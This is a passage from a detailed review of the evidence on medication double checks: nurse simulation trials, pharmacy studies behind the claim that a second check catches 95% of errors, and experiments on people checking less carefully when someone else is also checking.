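Reading the pump before the prescription, a method that ISMP Canada also recommends, made no clear difference. The fall from 90% to 80% could easily be due to chance, but White and colleagues had expected a rise. They concluded that the method had only moved confirmation bias to a later step. A nurse who had copied a wrong value from the pump onto the checklist then expected to find the same value on the prescription. Pfeiffer and colleagues describe the same problem with comparisons in general.

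The checklist's wording may also explain why the nurses did badly on labels that did not match the prescription. It listed each pump setting to check, but included only a general instruction to compare the label with the prescription.

White and colleagues measured a second checker's detection rate, which the ward studies could not do. That rate varied so much between types of error that an overall average would depend mainly on which errors the researchers planted. But the study had no group of nurses checking alone, so it cannot show whether two checkers are better than one. It was also small, and the researchers chose the errors instead of using ones that a real first checker had missed.

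Douglass and colleagues (2018) compared one checker with two. They randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to one of two versions of a scenario with a simulated adult patient. The nurses had to give insulin, for which their hospital required a double check, in one version and midazolam, a sedative that needed only a single check, in the other. Both versions contained a wrong dose and a wrong vial.

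| Planted error | Caught with a single check | Caught with a double check | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% | 5.0 (0.90 to 27.74) |
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% | 19.9 (1.0 to 408.5) |

These differences are large, but the samples are small. The dose figures correspond to 2 of 22 pairs with a single check and 7 of 21 with a double check. The vial figures do not fit groups of that size but do fit 7 of 13 pairs and 11 of 11, so only about half of the pairs seem to have counted towards that result. With these counts, an exact test shows that a gap as large as the one for the dose would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and a gap as large as the one for the vial less than 2% of the time.

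Readers have therefore drawn opposite conclusions from the same trial. Koyama's discussion treats it as showing no significant association between double-checking and errors. A reply in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, treats it as evidence in favour of double-checking. The reply interprets the vial result better, because the extremely wide range mostly reflects the difficulty of calculating an odds ratio when one group catches every error. For the dose, the trial was too small to settle the question. Berdot and Sabatier's commentary on the trial, *Medication errors may be reduced by double-checking method*, calls for new studies with more statistical power.

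Even a larger randomised trial of the same design could not separate the effect of a second nurse from the effect of the drug, because every pair with a double check also had insulin. Nurses learn to be wary of insulin and might have looked harder at it even when working alone. They may also know its usual doses better than those of midazolam. To separate the two effects, Douglass and colleagues would have had to use each drug with both methods, which would have meant asking some nurses to depart from their own hospital's policy.

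The difference between the two errors is easier to interpret, since it appears in both groups. A nurse can catch the wrong vial by comparing its label with the prescription. The wrong dose was in the prescription itself, so to catch it a nurse had to notice that it didn't suit the patient's weight, which Pfeiffer and colleagues call a plausibility review. They think this is probably the main reason nurses caught the wrong dose less often. White's results fit this explanation, since nurses caught most of the wrongly programmed pumps but none of the unsuitable orders.

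In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), two-thirds of the double-check pairs missed the wrong dose. Part of the reason was social, as Koyama notes that observers in this simulation saw junior nurses fail to correct errors made by more senior colleagues. Such a check can do more harm than no check, because a nurse who doubts the dose, and might have looked it up if working alone, can be falsely reassured by a colleague's agreement and go ahead.

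Koyama also reports that nurses discovered both errors more often during independent double checks than during primed ones. This is weak evidence for independent checking. Every double-check pair eventually caught the wrong vial, so the detection rate for that error cannot have differed between the two kinds of check. Douglass and colleagues also did not assign pairs to either kind of check, and pairs who chose to work separately may already have been more careful.

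### Children's nurses, alone and in pairs

After observing the wards at Derby, Alsulami ran a simulation in an empty bed space there. Twenty-one children's nurses took part. They prepared and gave medicines to two dummy patients alone on one day, and to two different ones with a colleague on another. Most of the planted problems were in the charts:

- A six-year-old was due paracetamol, but the front of her chart showed that she had already had a dose two hours earlier.
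- The same child was due gentamicin, an antibiotic that can be toxic, but nobody had recorded the result of her blood test for it.
- A baby's intravenous metronidazole was at the dose meant for rectal use.
- A ten-year-old with a penicillin allergy had a prescription for cefuroxime, which the nurse was supposed to query with a doctor first.

Nurses working alone caught 49 of 76 such problems (64%), and pairs caught 37 of 42 (88%). A difference this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The nurses also made five mistakes of their own in preparing or giving the drugs, four while alone and one in a pair. The two methods took about the same time.

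This result for judgement is much better than those of White and Douglass. The problems may have been easier, since the chart often contained a visible clue, such as a note of an allergy or an earlier dose. The nurses may also have helped each other. Derby's policy required them to work separately only when calculating a dose, so the pairs probably talked, and one nurse's doubt about an order could have prompted the other to look again. If so, the result somewhat supports the view of Pfeiffer and colleagues that independence matters less for judging an order than for comparing two items.

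The comparison somewhat favoured the pairs. Derby required two nurses for every medicine, so the nurses were not used to working alone. The researchers also gave feedback immediately after each session, so anyone who worked alone first would have been better prepared for the paired session.

The mix of problems probably differed too. One scenario contained three planted problems and the other five. The totals of 76 problems for single nurses and 42 for pairs fit 20 single nurses, 12 of whom had the shorter scenario, and 10 pairs, 4 of which did. In that case, the longer scenario supplied 71% of the pairs' problems but 53% of the single nurses'. If it was also easier, the pairs would look better than they were. It may well have been easier, because two of its five problems were the same mistake, an antibiotic prescribed four times a day instead of twice, and a nurse who spotted one would probably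 spot the other.

### A trial that enforced independence

None of these researchers made sure that the two nurses checked separately. Researchers did so in a trial published in March 2026, which the first section cited for its definition of a double check. They recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and ran 41 two-hour simulations, each with two nurses. The nurses gave some sets of medicines by single check and others by independent double check. The researchers randomised the order of the two methods and the sets of medicines, so they could compare the same nurses under both methods without tying one method to one drug as Douglass and colleagues had. Across 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 chances to catch a planted error.

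| | Errors caught with a single check | Errors caught with an independent double check | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
| Experienced nurses | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |
| Nurses with under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |

The ratio in the last column compares the two detection rates after statistical adjustment, so 1.11 means that nurses caught 11% more errors with an independent double check. Single checks missed about 34 errors in 100 and independent double checks missed about 22, a reduction of about a third. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, double checks would have missed only about 11 in 100.

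This is the best evidence that a second check can catch errors that one nurse would miss. It does not show how much of the benefit comes from independence, because no group did primed checks. A pair who told each other the dose might have caught almost as many errors, or no more than a single nurse. No trial so far has randomly assigned pairs to independent or primed checks, even though hospital policies put so much weight on the difference.

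Only the experienced nurses caught more errors with an independent double check, missing 17 or 18 in 100 compared with 37 when they worked alone. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, detection was six percentage points lower with the double check, but this gap almost disappears after adjusting for other differences (ratio 0.98). The range around that ratio runs from a 14% loss to an 11% gain, so a modest benefit for them is still possible. If double-checking helped both groups equally, a difference this large between them would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, according to a rough calculation from the two groups' ranges. The comparison by experience was a secondary analysis, though, and needs repeating before a hospital bases a policy on it.

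The less experienced nurses also did better when working alone, at 73.0% compared with 63.2%. Westbrook (2026), the trial's first author, calls this difference significant in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*. The published ranges for the two groups overlap and suggest that a gap of this size would arise by chance about 9% of the time, although an adjusted analysis could well give a firmer answer. Newer nurses may have done better because their training was more recent, or because they follow each step of the procedure while experienced nurses rely on habit. The experienced nurses may have gained more from a second check partly because they had more room to improve.

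Some pairs may have included one nurse from each experience group, and the practical lesson depends on how the researchers classed those pairs. For both single and double checking, the overall detection rate is what one would expect if the less experienced group had about 31% of the chances to catch an error. That share would be the same for both methods if the researchers classed each double check by one of its nurses, such as the first checker, or if the two nurses in a pair usually had similar experience. If the researchers had instead put mixed pairs in the less experienced group, that group's share of the double checks would have been much larger than its share of the single ones. If most pairs were nurses of similar experience, the result is of little use for judging the arrangement a ward manager would probably want, in which a senior nurse checks a junior one's work.

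An independent double check added 4.96 minutes per set of medicines (range 2.10 to 7.83). This is the extra time for a whole set, so it is not comparable with the 6.4 minutes that the Sydney observers measured for each check on the ward. The nurses' opinion may matter more than the added time. Westbrook reports that they overwhelmingly thought independent double checks were not feasible on a busy ward and were not what they normally did.

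### Nurses who caught less as first checkers

The trial also tested for social loafing by comparing how many errors a nurse caught in a single check with how many the nurse caught as first checker in an independent double check. The two jobs are nearly the same, since the first checker has no colleague's result to rely on. The main difference is that the first checker knows someone else will check afterwards.

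Westbrook reports that nurses were 10% less likely to catch a planted error when working in pairs. That figure is for the individual nurse, while the 11% gain in the main result is for what the two nurses caught between them. In the trial, pairs caught more errors than single nurses even though the first checker did worse than usual. Westbrook's article is written for hospital staff and argues against compulsory double-checking, and someone who reads only that article could easily conclude that pairs catch fewer errors.

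The drop was largest among the less experienced nurses, whose detection rate was 26% higher in single checks than as first checkers. They caught 73% of errors alone, which implies about 58% as first checkers. A 10% drop across all nurses implies an overall first-checker rate of about 60%, and therefore a rate of about 60% for the experienced nurses too, compared with 63% alone. These figures are approximate because the published comparisons are adjusted. They suggest that both groups performed about equally well as first checkers, and that the experienced group's double checks did better mainly because the second checker caught more additional errors.

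For the less experienced nurses, the second check roughly made up for the drop in how many errors the first checker caught. They caught 73% of the errors alone, about 58% as first checkers, and 67% once the second nurse had also checked. The first section of this report described this possibility in the abstract, and it seems to have happened here with nurses who followed the procedure correctly.

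The researchers measured errors caught, not effort, so less effort is the obvious explanation but an untested one. A nurse working alone keeps the medicine until the patient gets it, and may notice a mistake late, for example while rereading the label at the bedside. A first checker who hands the medicine over for the second check may lose some of those chances. A nurse may also work differently with a colleague waiting, and a newer nurse might feel more hurried than a senior one. Laboratory experiments can separate these explanations better than studies of drug rounds can.

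### From a simulation to a ward

A simulation has to contain many errors to be worth running. In the 2026 trial, nurses had 55 chances to catch an error for every 100 doses. The Sydney figures show that nurses on real wards also make plenty of errors, but many of those are slips of technique or timing. A chart or vial that is already wrong when the nurse picks it up is probably much less common. A nurse who finds two such errors in half an hour of simulation will expect a third. On a ward, the same nurse may check hundreds of correct doses before meeting a dangerous one, and would probably miss a larger share of them.

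The nurses also know that someone is studying them, which should make them more careful but does not guarantee a thorough check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation published in December 2025, nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors prepared an opioid in a room with planted hazards. They identified or avoided a median of 6 out of 8 hazards, but completed a median of only 1 of the 7 items in the double check. The dose was the item they checked most often, and only 48% checked it. Only 55% noticed that the drug was the wrong strength or form, and 60% noticed that the name on the wristband did not match the electronic record.

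A comparison between two methods should be more reliable than either detection rate on its own, because the artificial conditions affect both, though perhaps not equally. Social loafing is probably weaker under observation, since each nurse knows that a researcher will see a missed error. Trust in a colleague also builds up over months of checks that find nothing, which a two-hour session cannot reproduce. The gain of 11% from independent double-checking may therefore be higher than it would be on a ward, even if the nurses there kept to the procedure.

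The simulations may instead understate how much a second nurse helps to catch the first nurse's own mistakes. Most planted errors are already in the prescription, the pump or the supplied drug when the checkers arrive, so both nurses are seeing them for the first time. A nurse who has misread a prescription, as in the insulin example, is less likely to notice the mistake than a colleague who has not yet settled on a reading. Alsulami recorded the nurses' own slips, but there were too few to show whether the second nurse made a difference, with four among nurses working alone and one among the pairs.

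## Pharmacy checks and the claim that a second check catches 95% of errors

Supporters of double-checking often say that a second person catches 95% of errors, but that figure comes from pharmacies, where checking is a different job. Nurses caught a far smaller share in most of the simulations.

In a hospital pharmacy, one person fills the order and another compares the finished product with it. Many hospitals use unit doses, which are packages that each hold a single dose. *Unit-Dose Drug Distribution Systems* describes a common arrangement in which pharmacists verify the doctors' orders and technicians then put the drugs into carts for the wards. A second technician or a pharmacist typically checks the filled doses, according to *Double-Checking*. The checker often works later and in a separate area, with nobody there to say what the package should contain. Checking is also part of the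 checker's planned work, whereas a nurse usually has to leave other patients to do it.

This separation removes spoken hints, but the checker still sees the drug and label that the first person chose. Pharmacies also don't check everything. *Double-Checking* reports that in Canada in 2003, pharmacists usually entered orders into the computer without a colleague checking them. Some pharmacies checked only the medicines for critical care, and a pharmacist alone on a night or weekend shift might send medicines out without a second check.

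### Where the 95% figure comes from

ISMP's 2019 article on double checks cites two studies for the 95% figure: *Using process control charts to monitor dispensing and checking errors*, by Campbell and Facchinetti (1998), and a technical report from a Cincinnati laboratory by Grasha and colleagues (2001). Two Pharmacy Times articles, *Mental Errors in the Pharmacy* (2002) and *Double Checks Are Worth the Time They Take* (2003), also cover this research. The four accounts differ on what the 95% refers to.

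| Account | What people caught |
|---|---|
| Pharmacy Times, November 2002 | 95% of the errors that pharmacists had missed in an earlier check of their own work |
| ISMP, March 2003, reprinted in *Double-Checking* | About 95% of mistakes when checking the work of others |
| Pharmacy Times, September 2003 | 93% to 97% of planted errors in independent double checks |
| ISMP, June 2019 | "Up to 95%" of errors in independent double checks |

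The 2002 version is hard to reconcile with the others because it describes a pharmacist rechecking their own work rather than a second person checking it. The 2003 Pharmacy Times article adds that people in a pharmacy simulation were significantly better at finding other people's mistakes than their own. If they had found 95% of their own mistakes, they could have done only slightly better with other people's. One of the accounts probably applies the 95% figure to the wrong kind of check.

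Other results in the 2002 article also fit poorly with such a high rate. Pharmacists who received feedback and set goals improved their ability to detect and prevent errors by 103%. Even those who aimed only to maintain their performance detected 22% more errors. If these are changes in the detection rate, the pharmacists cannot have started near 95%.

The best support for the 95% figure is an experiment in which Grasha and colleagues planted errors in medication carts and sample orders. Because they knew how many errors there were, they could calculate a true detection rate. ISMP describes the checks as independent. But White and colleagues, who ran the chemotherapy simulation in Toronto, point out that the frequently cited study reporting 93% to 97% gave no details of how people did the checks, so it is unclear what the checkers compared, how obvious the errors were and how many each checker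 encountered in a session.

In a similar experiment, reported in *Workload, Error Detection, and Experienced Stress in a Simulated Pharmacy Verification Task*, Reilley, Grasha and Schafer (2002) trained 102 college-age people to look for errors in simulated prescriptions. Each had two hours to check either 72 or 120 orders. Those with 120 orders had trouble with data-entry mistakes, and their detection rates varied substantially. The interferon error in the first section was a data-entry mistake.

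ISMP's 2019 article states that neither workload nor time on shift affected the 95% rate, but Reilley and colleagues found that accuracy declined modestly with the heavier workload. The 2002 Pharmacy Times article reports that pharmacists detected fewer mistakes the longer they continued at one activity, and it recommends a short break or a change of task before checking. Time on shift and unbroken time on one task are different measures, so the two articles' statements about time could both be true. A hospital should not assume that someone who checks carts all afternoon will keep catching 95% of errors.

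Campbell and Facchinetti's study is harder to judge. Its title mentions process control charts, which plot a rate over time to show when it drifts, so they seem to have followed routine work. According to ISMP's summary, an independent double check detected 95% of errors and cut the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. But ISMP used the same numbers in a worked example in March 2003, so the 0.25% may have been calculated as 5% of 5% rather than measured by counting the errors that left the pharmacy.

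### From 10% to 0.5%

ISMP infers from the 95% figure that an independent double check can reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5% (10% × 5%). This treats "up to 95%" as the usual result, although ISMP's own list of studies includes much lower rates. According to the list, a second person detected 58% of errors in anaesthesia, which would reduce a 10% error rate to 4.2%. In White's simulation, it gives a detection rate of 15% for wrong-patient errors with the existing checklist, which would reduce the error rate to 8.5%.

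The calculation also assumes that the first person is just as careful when a second check will follow. In the 2026 simulation trial, nurses caught fewer errors as first checkers than they did alone. If the same happened in a pharmacy and the initial error rate rose from 10% to 12%, the final rate would rise from 0.5% to 0.6% with a 95% detection rate, but from 4.2% to about 5% with a 58% detection rate.

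Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) repeats ISMP Canada's calculation that a second check reduces a 5% error rate to 1 in 400. But it also estimates that double-checking reduces medication errors by about 30%, which would lower a 5% rate only to 3.5%, or about 1 in 29. It adds that in other industries a supervisor checking someone else's work may miss 10% or more of the errors.

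### What pharmacists catch in routine work

The most informative pharmacy study had observers count real errors. Jennifer Cina and colleagues (2006) watched dispensing in an American hospital pharmacy for seven months. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which helped to pay for the study, summarises it in *Hospital pharmacy medication dispensing is highly accurate, but still inadequate*. Technicians filled 140,755 doses and made errors in 5,075 (3.6%). In their routine check, pharmacists caught 4,016 of these errors (79%) and missed 1,059. If they had caught 95%, they would have missed about 254.

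The 21% that they missed is close to a conditional miss rate, but the technicians were filling orders, not carrying out a formal first check. ISMP's multiplication works when the miss rate is measured on the actual errors. Here, 21% of 3.6% is 0.75%, the share of doses that would have left the pharmacy with an undetected error.

Of the missed errors, 249 could have harmed a patient, including 70 that were serious and two that were life-threatening. Most of the potentially harmful ones involved the wrong drug, strength or dosage form, which a checker should be able to find by comparing the package with the order. A panel of doctors judged 26 errors to be potentially life-threatening. If that number covers both caught and missed errors, pharmacists caught 24 of the 26, which is better than their overall rate of 79%. A checker who catches 79% of errors would catch at least 24 of 26 about 7%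 of the time, so this is only weak evidence that pharmacists were more alert to the worst mistakes.

The error rate was highest, at 6%, when technicians filled carts, a task that requires a different set of medicines for each patient. But the largest number of errors occurred in restocking automated dispensing cabinets, which accounted for two-thirds of all doses. AHRQ notes that filling and checking medicines for these cabinets is repetitive, high-volume work, which can lead to many errors.

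Random checks in community pharmacies suggest the same thing. According to the 2003 Pharmacy Times article, pharmacists who inspected 5,700 completed prescriptions awaiting collection found errors in 4.2%. In another study, pharmacists compared 15,600 prescription forms with their computer labels and found discrepancies in 2.6%. ISMP describes the first result as 4.2% of errors, but it is 4.2% of prescriptions. Neither figure is a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the inspecting pharmacists missed.

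The 4.2% figure provides another test of the 95% claim. If a second person had already checked these prescriptions and caught 95% of the errors, the 4.2% would be the remaining twentieth, and about 84% of the prescriptions would have been wrong at first. That is not believable. Either many of the prescriptions had never had a second check, or the check missed far more than 5% of the errors.

The Center for Health Design's *Medication Dispensing Errors in Community Pharmacies* covers 50 American pharmacies. Staff caught 74 errors among 5,784 prescriptions and missed 91, a catch rate of 45%. Some staff may have caught their own mistakes, so the rate measures the pharmacies' whole process rather than the second check alone.

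### How reports can flatter a check

When the Glasgow children's hospital began to require two people to check every medicine before it left the pharmacy, reported dispensing errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year. Alsulami and colleagues give the counts as 18 in the 22 months before the change and 21 in the 43 months after. The drop was about 40%, but with so few errors, a difference this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. If the new check had caught 95% of the errors that used to escape, about two would have remained in those 43 months.

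Alsulami and colleagues doubt the result because the reported numbers are so low that staff must have left many errors unreported. By comparison, Cina's observers found 1,059 missed errors in seven months in one hospital. Staff may also have reported a larger share of errors after the policy changed, because they had just been told to take dispensing errors seriously. This would hide some of the policy's benefit.

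Relying on reports can also make a check look nearly perfect. In a British hospital pharmacy, staff found errors in 2.1% of 4,849 items at the final check, while over a year people outside the pharmacy reported errors in only 0.02% of 194,584 items. These figures suggest that the final check missed about 1 error in 100. But an error that got past the check counted only if someone outside the pharmacy noticed and reported it. If they reported 1 in 20 of these errors, the check missed about 16 in 100.

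### Technicians who check technicians

Some pharmacies let trained technicians do the final check in place of a pharmacist. Two hospitals in Los Angeles County sought a waiver from California's pharmacy regulations to try this. *Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists* reports accuracy of 99.89% for technicians and 99.52% for pharmacists. These percentages are not comparable to the 95% claim because they do not measure the share of errors caught. If accuracy means the share of doses that are correct after the check, the pharmacists in Cina's study would have scored 99.25% even though they missed a fifth of the errors.

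The comparison between technicians and pharmacists is more useful. Technicians left about a quarter as many errors, assuming both groups' cassettes started with similar numbers. The technicians had completed special training and certification, and the researchers had measured the pharmacists in an earlier phase. Training or a change in how the cassettes were filled could explain some of the difference, but there is no sign that the less qualified checkers did worse at this task.

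A later study, *Evaluation of community pharmacy tech-check-tech as a strategy for practice advancement*, illustrates how hard it is to count errors that two people both miss. A technician checked each filled prescription and sent those that seemed correct to a pharmacist, who recorded any that were incorrect. A prescription counted as correct if both missed its error, so overlapping misses would have inflated the technician's score. The researchers measured pharmacists' accuracy by direct observation instead, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

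Pharmacists can add more when they review the order itself. At a Chinese centre that prepares intravenous drugs, pharmacists rechecked prescriptions that review software had already approved. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* reports that they identified 400 improper prescriptions out of 39,810, compared with 94 out of 39,798 in the control group. The problems included wrong doses, unsuitable dilution fluids and drug combinations without supporting evidence. If both groups had the same rate of improper prescriptions, the control process found no more than about a quarter of them.

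Errors in preparing the drugs also fell, from 0.57% to 0.22%. The centre had introduced other measures too, so the drop cannot all be attributed to rechecking. Even together, the measures cut these errors by about 61%, well short of the claimed 95%.

### The 95% figure applied to a ward

The geriatric trial by Kruse and colleagues recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses when one nurse gave the medicines and 2.12 with two nurses. If the second check had caught 95% of errors, the rate with two nurses would have been 0.15. The recorded rate was about 14 times as high, and chance cannot explain this gap. The published ranges are consistent with a reduction of roughly 7% to 46%. Allowing for clusters of errors would widen that range, but not to anywhere close to 95%.

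Poor counting is also unlikely to explain the gap. Most errors in the trial went unrecorded, whether nurses worked in pairs or alone. For a 95% reduction to appear as 29%, pairs would have had to record their errors about 14 times as completely as nurses working alone.

The kind of error probably matters more. A pharmacy checker can compare a finished package with the order. Nurses in White's simulation had a similar task, and they caught 80% to 90% of wrongly programmed pumps. On a ward, some errors leave nothing to compare, as when two nurses on a round both forget a tablet. But even in a pharmacy, the pharmacists in Cina's study caught 79% of errors, most of which were visible on the package. That is a much safer figure than 95% for planning a pharmacy check, though it comes from a single hospital.

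The setting may account for some of the remaining difference. The nurses in the geriatric trial gave the medicines together, so each could influence the other, and the second nurse had no separate time or place to check. But working apart does not stop people from relying on each other. When staff at the British hospital pharmacy explained their dispensing errors, one cause was that they relied on others to find and correct mistakes.

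## Why people check less carefully when someone else is checking too

The 2026 simulation trial could not show whether less effort was the reason nurses caught fewer errors as first checkers. Psychologists can measure effort more directly in a laboratory by recording how many items people check and how long they spend on each. They can also control what each person knows about a partner's work.

### Two people watching the same system

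Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, asked 36 people, nearly all students, to run a simulated control room for a chemical plant. Each person had three tasks at once. Two, ordering chemicals and changing the coolant, were theirs alone. The third was to monitor an automated system that diagnosed problems in the plant's reaction chambers and decided how to respond. The researchers told participants the system was reliable but not perfect. To check a diagnosis, a participant had to open two readings, and had five seconds to start before the diagnosis disappeared.

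Some participants worked alone. Others met a partner who would sit at the next workstation, behind a partition. They were told that they were both responsible for the monitoring and that only their joint performance would count. The partnership was staged, and the researchers combined the partners' results afterwards, counting a diagnosis as checked if either had checked it.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses (78%), while those with a partner each checked 85 (59%). A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Together, the two partners in a pair covered 125 (87%). They would have covered about 137 if each had checked as many as people working alone and had skipped diagnoses at random.

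The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that social loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second person. The experiment was too small to show that. By a rough calculation from the published test, the true difference could be from 6 fewer checks to 31 more, a range that includes both no benefit and the full benefit of 25 extra checks. The test also appears to have counted each pair's score twice, once for each partner. If so, the range should be even wider.

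The evidence is stronger that each person checks less when they have a partner. The difference also grew over the 48 minutes, as people working alone gradually checked more and those with a partner checked slightly less. Most of the pairs' lead over people working alone came in the first eight minutes.

The automated system never made a mistake in that experiment, so there were no errors to miss. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, ran two more experiments that measured how many failures people found and tested a remedy. Some of the people with a partner again expected only the pair to be evaluated. They checked less than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures, and the pairs did no better than one person. Others expected individual feedback afterwards. They did about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person. The feedback was due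 only after the experiment, so expecting it must have been enough to improve their checking.

A loss of 25% can cancel the benefit of a second person, depending on how hard the task is. Suppose one person alone catches 8 failures in 9, but only 6 in 9 when working with a partner. If the partners' misses are unrelated, the pair misses a third of a third, or 1 in 9, which is no better than one person alone. But if one person alone catches only 4 in 9, each partner catches 3 in 9 and the pair catches 5 in 9. A second person therefore has the least to add when the check is easy and one careful person would nearly always get it right, so a small drop in effort can cancel the gain.

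### One check after another

In these experiments both people watched at the same time, so neither was a first or second checker. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises two experiments in which Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied checks done in sequence. Participants again had three tasks at once, including checking the quality of chemicals. They checked the chemicals either alone or as the first or second checker in a pair.

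In the first experiment, second checkers could not see their partner's verdicts. Neither checker reduced their effort, although the researchers had expected both to. In the other experiment, second checkers saw the verdicts of a highly reliable partner. They checked much less and caught fewer defects than people working alone, while first checkers kept up their effort. Second checkers did not shift the saved effort to the task that was theirs alone, where it would have been more useful. Even so, pairs in both experiments checked more chemicals and found more defects than people working alone.

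Cymek then repeated the comparison with a harder task, which participants did on its own. They had to find the letter E and ignore the letter F in 320 images designed to resemble mammograms. Only 32 of the images contained an E, and those held 36 Es in total. The images were blurred except where the participant moved a sharpening tool, so the computer could record how much of each image a person had uncovered. A coloured frame warned people who were taking too long but did not stop them.

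In the first experiment, the second checker could not see the first checker's marks. In the next, the marks were visible but came from a script, which marked every target correctly in the first three-quarters of the images and none in the last quarter, to imitate a reliable colleague who becomes tired or distracted. The table gives results for 60 people with hidden marks and 57 with visible ones.

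| | Hidden marks: targets found | Visible marks: targets found in the last quarter | Visible marks: seconds per image | Visible marks: false alarms in the whole session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 40% | 36% | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| First checker | 50% | 44% | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| Second checker | 46% | 34% | 7.0 | 0.4 |
| Pair combined | 71% | 67% | 16.0 | 4.3 |

When the marks were hidden, neither checker showed signs of relaxing. Pairs found 71% of the targets, more than the 64% or so expected if each checker had performed like someone working alone. Pairs exceeded that figure because both checkers did slightly better than people working alone, although those differences could be due to chance.

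With visible marks, second checkers spent clearly less time on each image than first checkers. But compared with people working alone, they were only slightly faster and found almost as many of the targets their partner had supposedly missed. The effect was much smaller than in the 2022 experiment with visible verdicts. Cymek suggests this is because the 2022 participants had other tasks to do as well, and people with too much to do have more reason to leave some of it to a partner. Nurses on a busy ward also have many other tasks, so they are more like the 2022 participants.

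The 67% figure for pairs with visible marks is partly artificial, because it combines the targets found by real first checkers with those found by second checkers who saw marks made by a script. In a real pair, the second checker would have seen that the first was missing about half the targets, and might have searched harder.

An older experiment by Conte and Jacobs (1997), which Cymek describes, supports this. People looked for errors in documents that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable. Marija Bertović (2016) tested whether a colleague's reputation alone makes people check less carefully. She told some second inspectors of ultrasound images of a copper component that the first inspector was highly experienced, and told others only that they would be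 working with another person. Both groups then saw marks for only 66% of the flaws, and they found about the same share of flaws as each other. Seeing the colleague's work seems to have influenced the inspectors more than hearing about the colleague's experience.

Hospital staff would rarely notice if a colleague missed a third of the errors, because most doses are already correct before the second nurse checks them. Even a careless first checker can look reliable for months.

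### Checking together or apart

Partners in the Berlin experiments worked without talking, whereas nurses usually talk to each other during a check. *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of working. In a 32-minute simulation, 198 people worked in pairs to spot trains on the wrong route. Independent double-checking was more accurate than collaborative double-checking in identifying these trains.

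No trial has compared independent and primed checks in hospitals, and this experiment comes closest. But a collaborative check differs slightly from a primed one, because the partners can also divide the work or help each other with a difficult case. The result also does not show why collaboration did worse. One partner may have made less effort, or may have looked just as carefully but accepted the other's wrong answer. Everyone worked in pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether two people did better than one.

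People were more accurate on tasks that involved matching information than on those that required critical analysis, as nurses were in the simulations by White and Douglass. Interruptions made no measurable difference, although nurses often blame them for poor checks. An interruption in a short simulation may be easier to recover from than one that takes a nurse to another patient.

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed high-risk industries other than healthcare in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* and found nine studies, most of fair quality. Two were about aviation, three involved chemical manufacturing, and four were psychology experiments on proofreading or searching images. None found that two people were better than one at detecting errors.

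This is weaker evidence against double-checking than it sounds. A small study can easily miss a real benefit, as the 2016 control-room experiment shows. Nine studies is also few for a practice these industries have relied on for decades, and four of them were general psychology experiments. The Berlin chemical-plant studies used a simulator and mostly student participants, so they cannot show how experienced operators behave in a real plant. Cymek's 2024 experiments, published after the review, found a large advantage for pairs. We can conclude that industry adopted two-person checks without good evidence, but not that the checks don't work.

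### What hospital staff say about the second check

Laboratory experiments mostly use strangers who work together for about an hour, whereas hospital staff check each other's work for years. Several researchers have asked hospital staff what goes wrong with these checks.

In *Double checking medicines*, Armitage (2008) examined 991 reports of medication errors and then interviewed 40 health professionals at an acute hospital in northern England. The reports showed that errors had happened despite a double check, but the hospital did not appear to have investigated how the check had failed, so the explanations come from the interviews. Thirty-four interviewees discussed double-checking at length and thought staff did it inconsistently. Armitage grouped their explanations under deference to authority, reduced responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time.

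Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer asked a larger group similar questions in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. They sent their survey to all 389 cancer nurses at three Swiss hospitals, and 274 replied.

| Statement | Nurses who agreed |
|---|---|
| It is reassuring to know that a colleague will check dangerous drugs I have prepared | 95% |
| I notice when I am inattentive | 95% |
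| I am confident that I detect every important inconsistency | 83% |
| I am particularly vigilant when a drug requires a double check | 66% |
| A double check means that responsibility is shared | 49% |
| Two people sometimes make the same mistake during a double check | 45% |
| Some colleagues rely too much on the second person | 30% |
| The double check is often a superficial routine | 28% |
| I sometimes rely too much on the second person | 15% |

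Twice as many nurses said their colleagues relied too much on someone else as said they did so themselves. Some may have been unaware of their own reliance or unwilling to report it, but the gap could also arise if many nurses were thinking of the same few colleagues. The answers don't show how often such reliance leads to a missed error. Still, 94% were convinced that double-checking as their unit did it was beneficial, and only 7% thought there were too many checks.

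Trust in double-checking can itself be a problem. *Double checking: a second look* (Hewitt, Chreim and Forster, 2016) drew on 85 interviews with staff in general medicine, obstetrics and newborn care at one hospital. It found that staff accepted double-checking as a stand-alone safeguard, although they had different ideas of what it involved, and that double-checking discouraged them from reporting near misses. *Hospital-Based Views and Practices Related to Incident Reporting and Patient Safety* (Hewitt, 2015) reports that general medicine staff tended to fix a near miss and forget about it because it had not harmed the patient.

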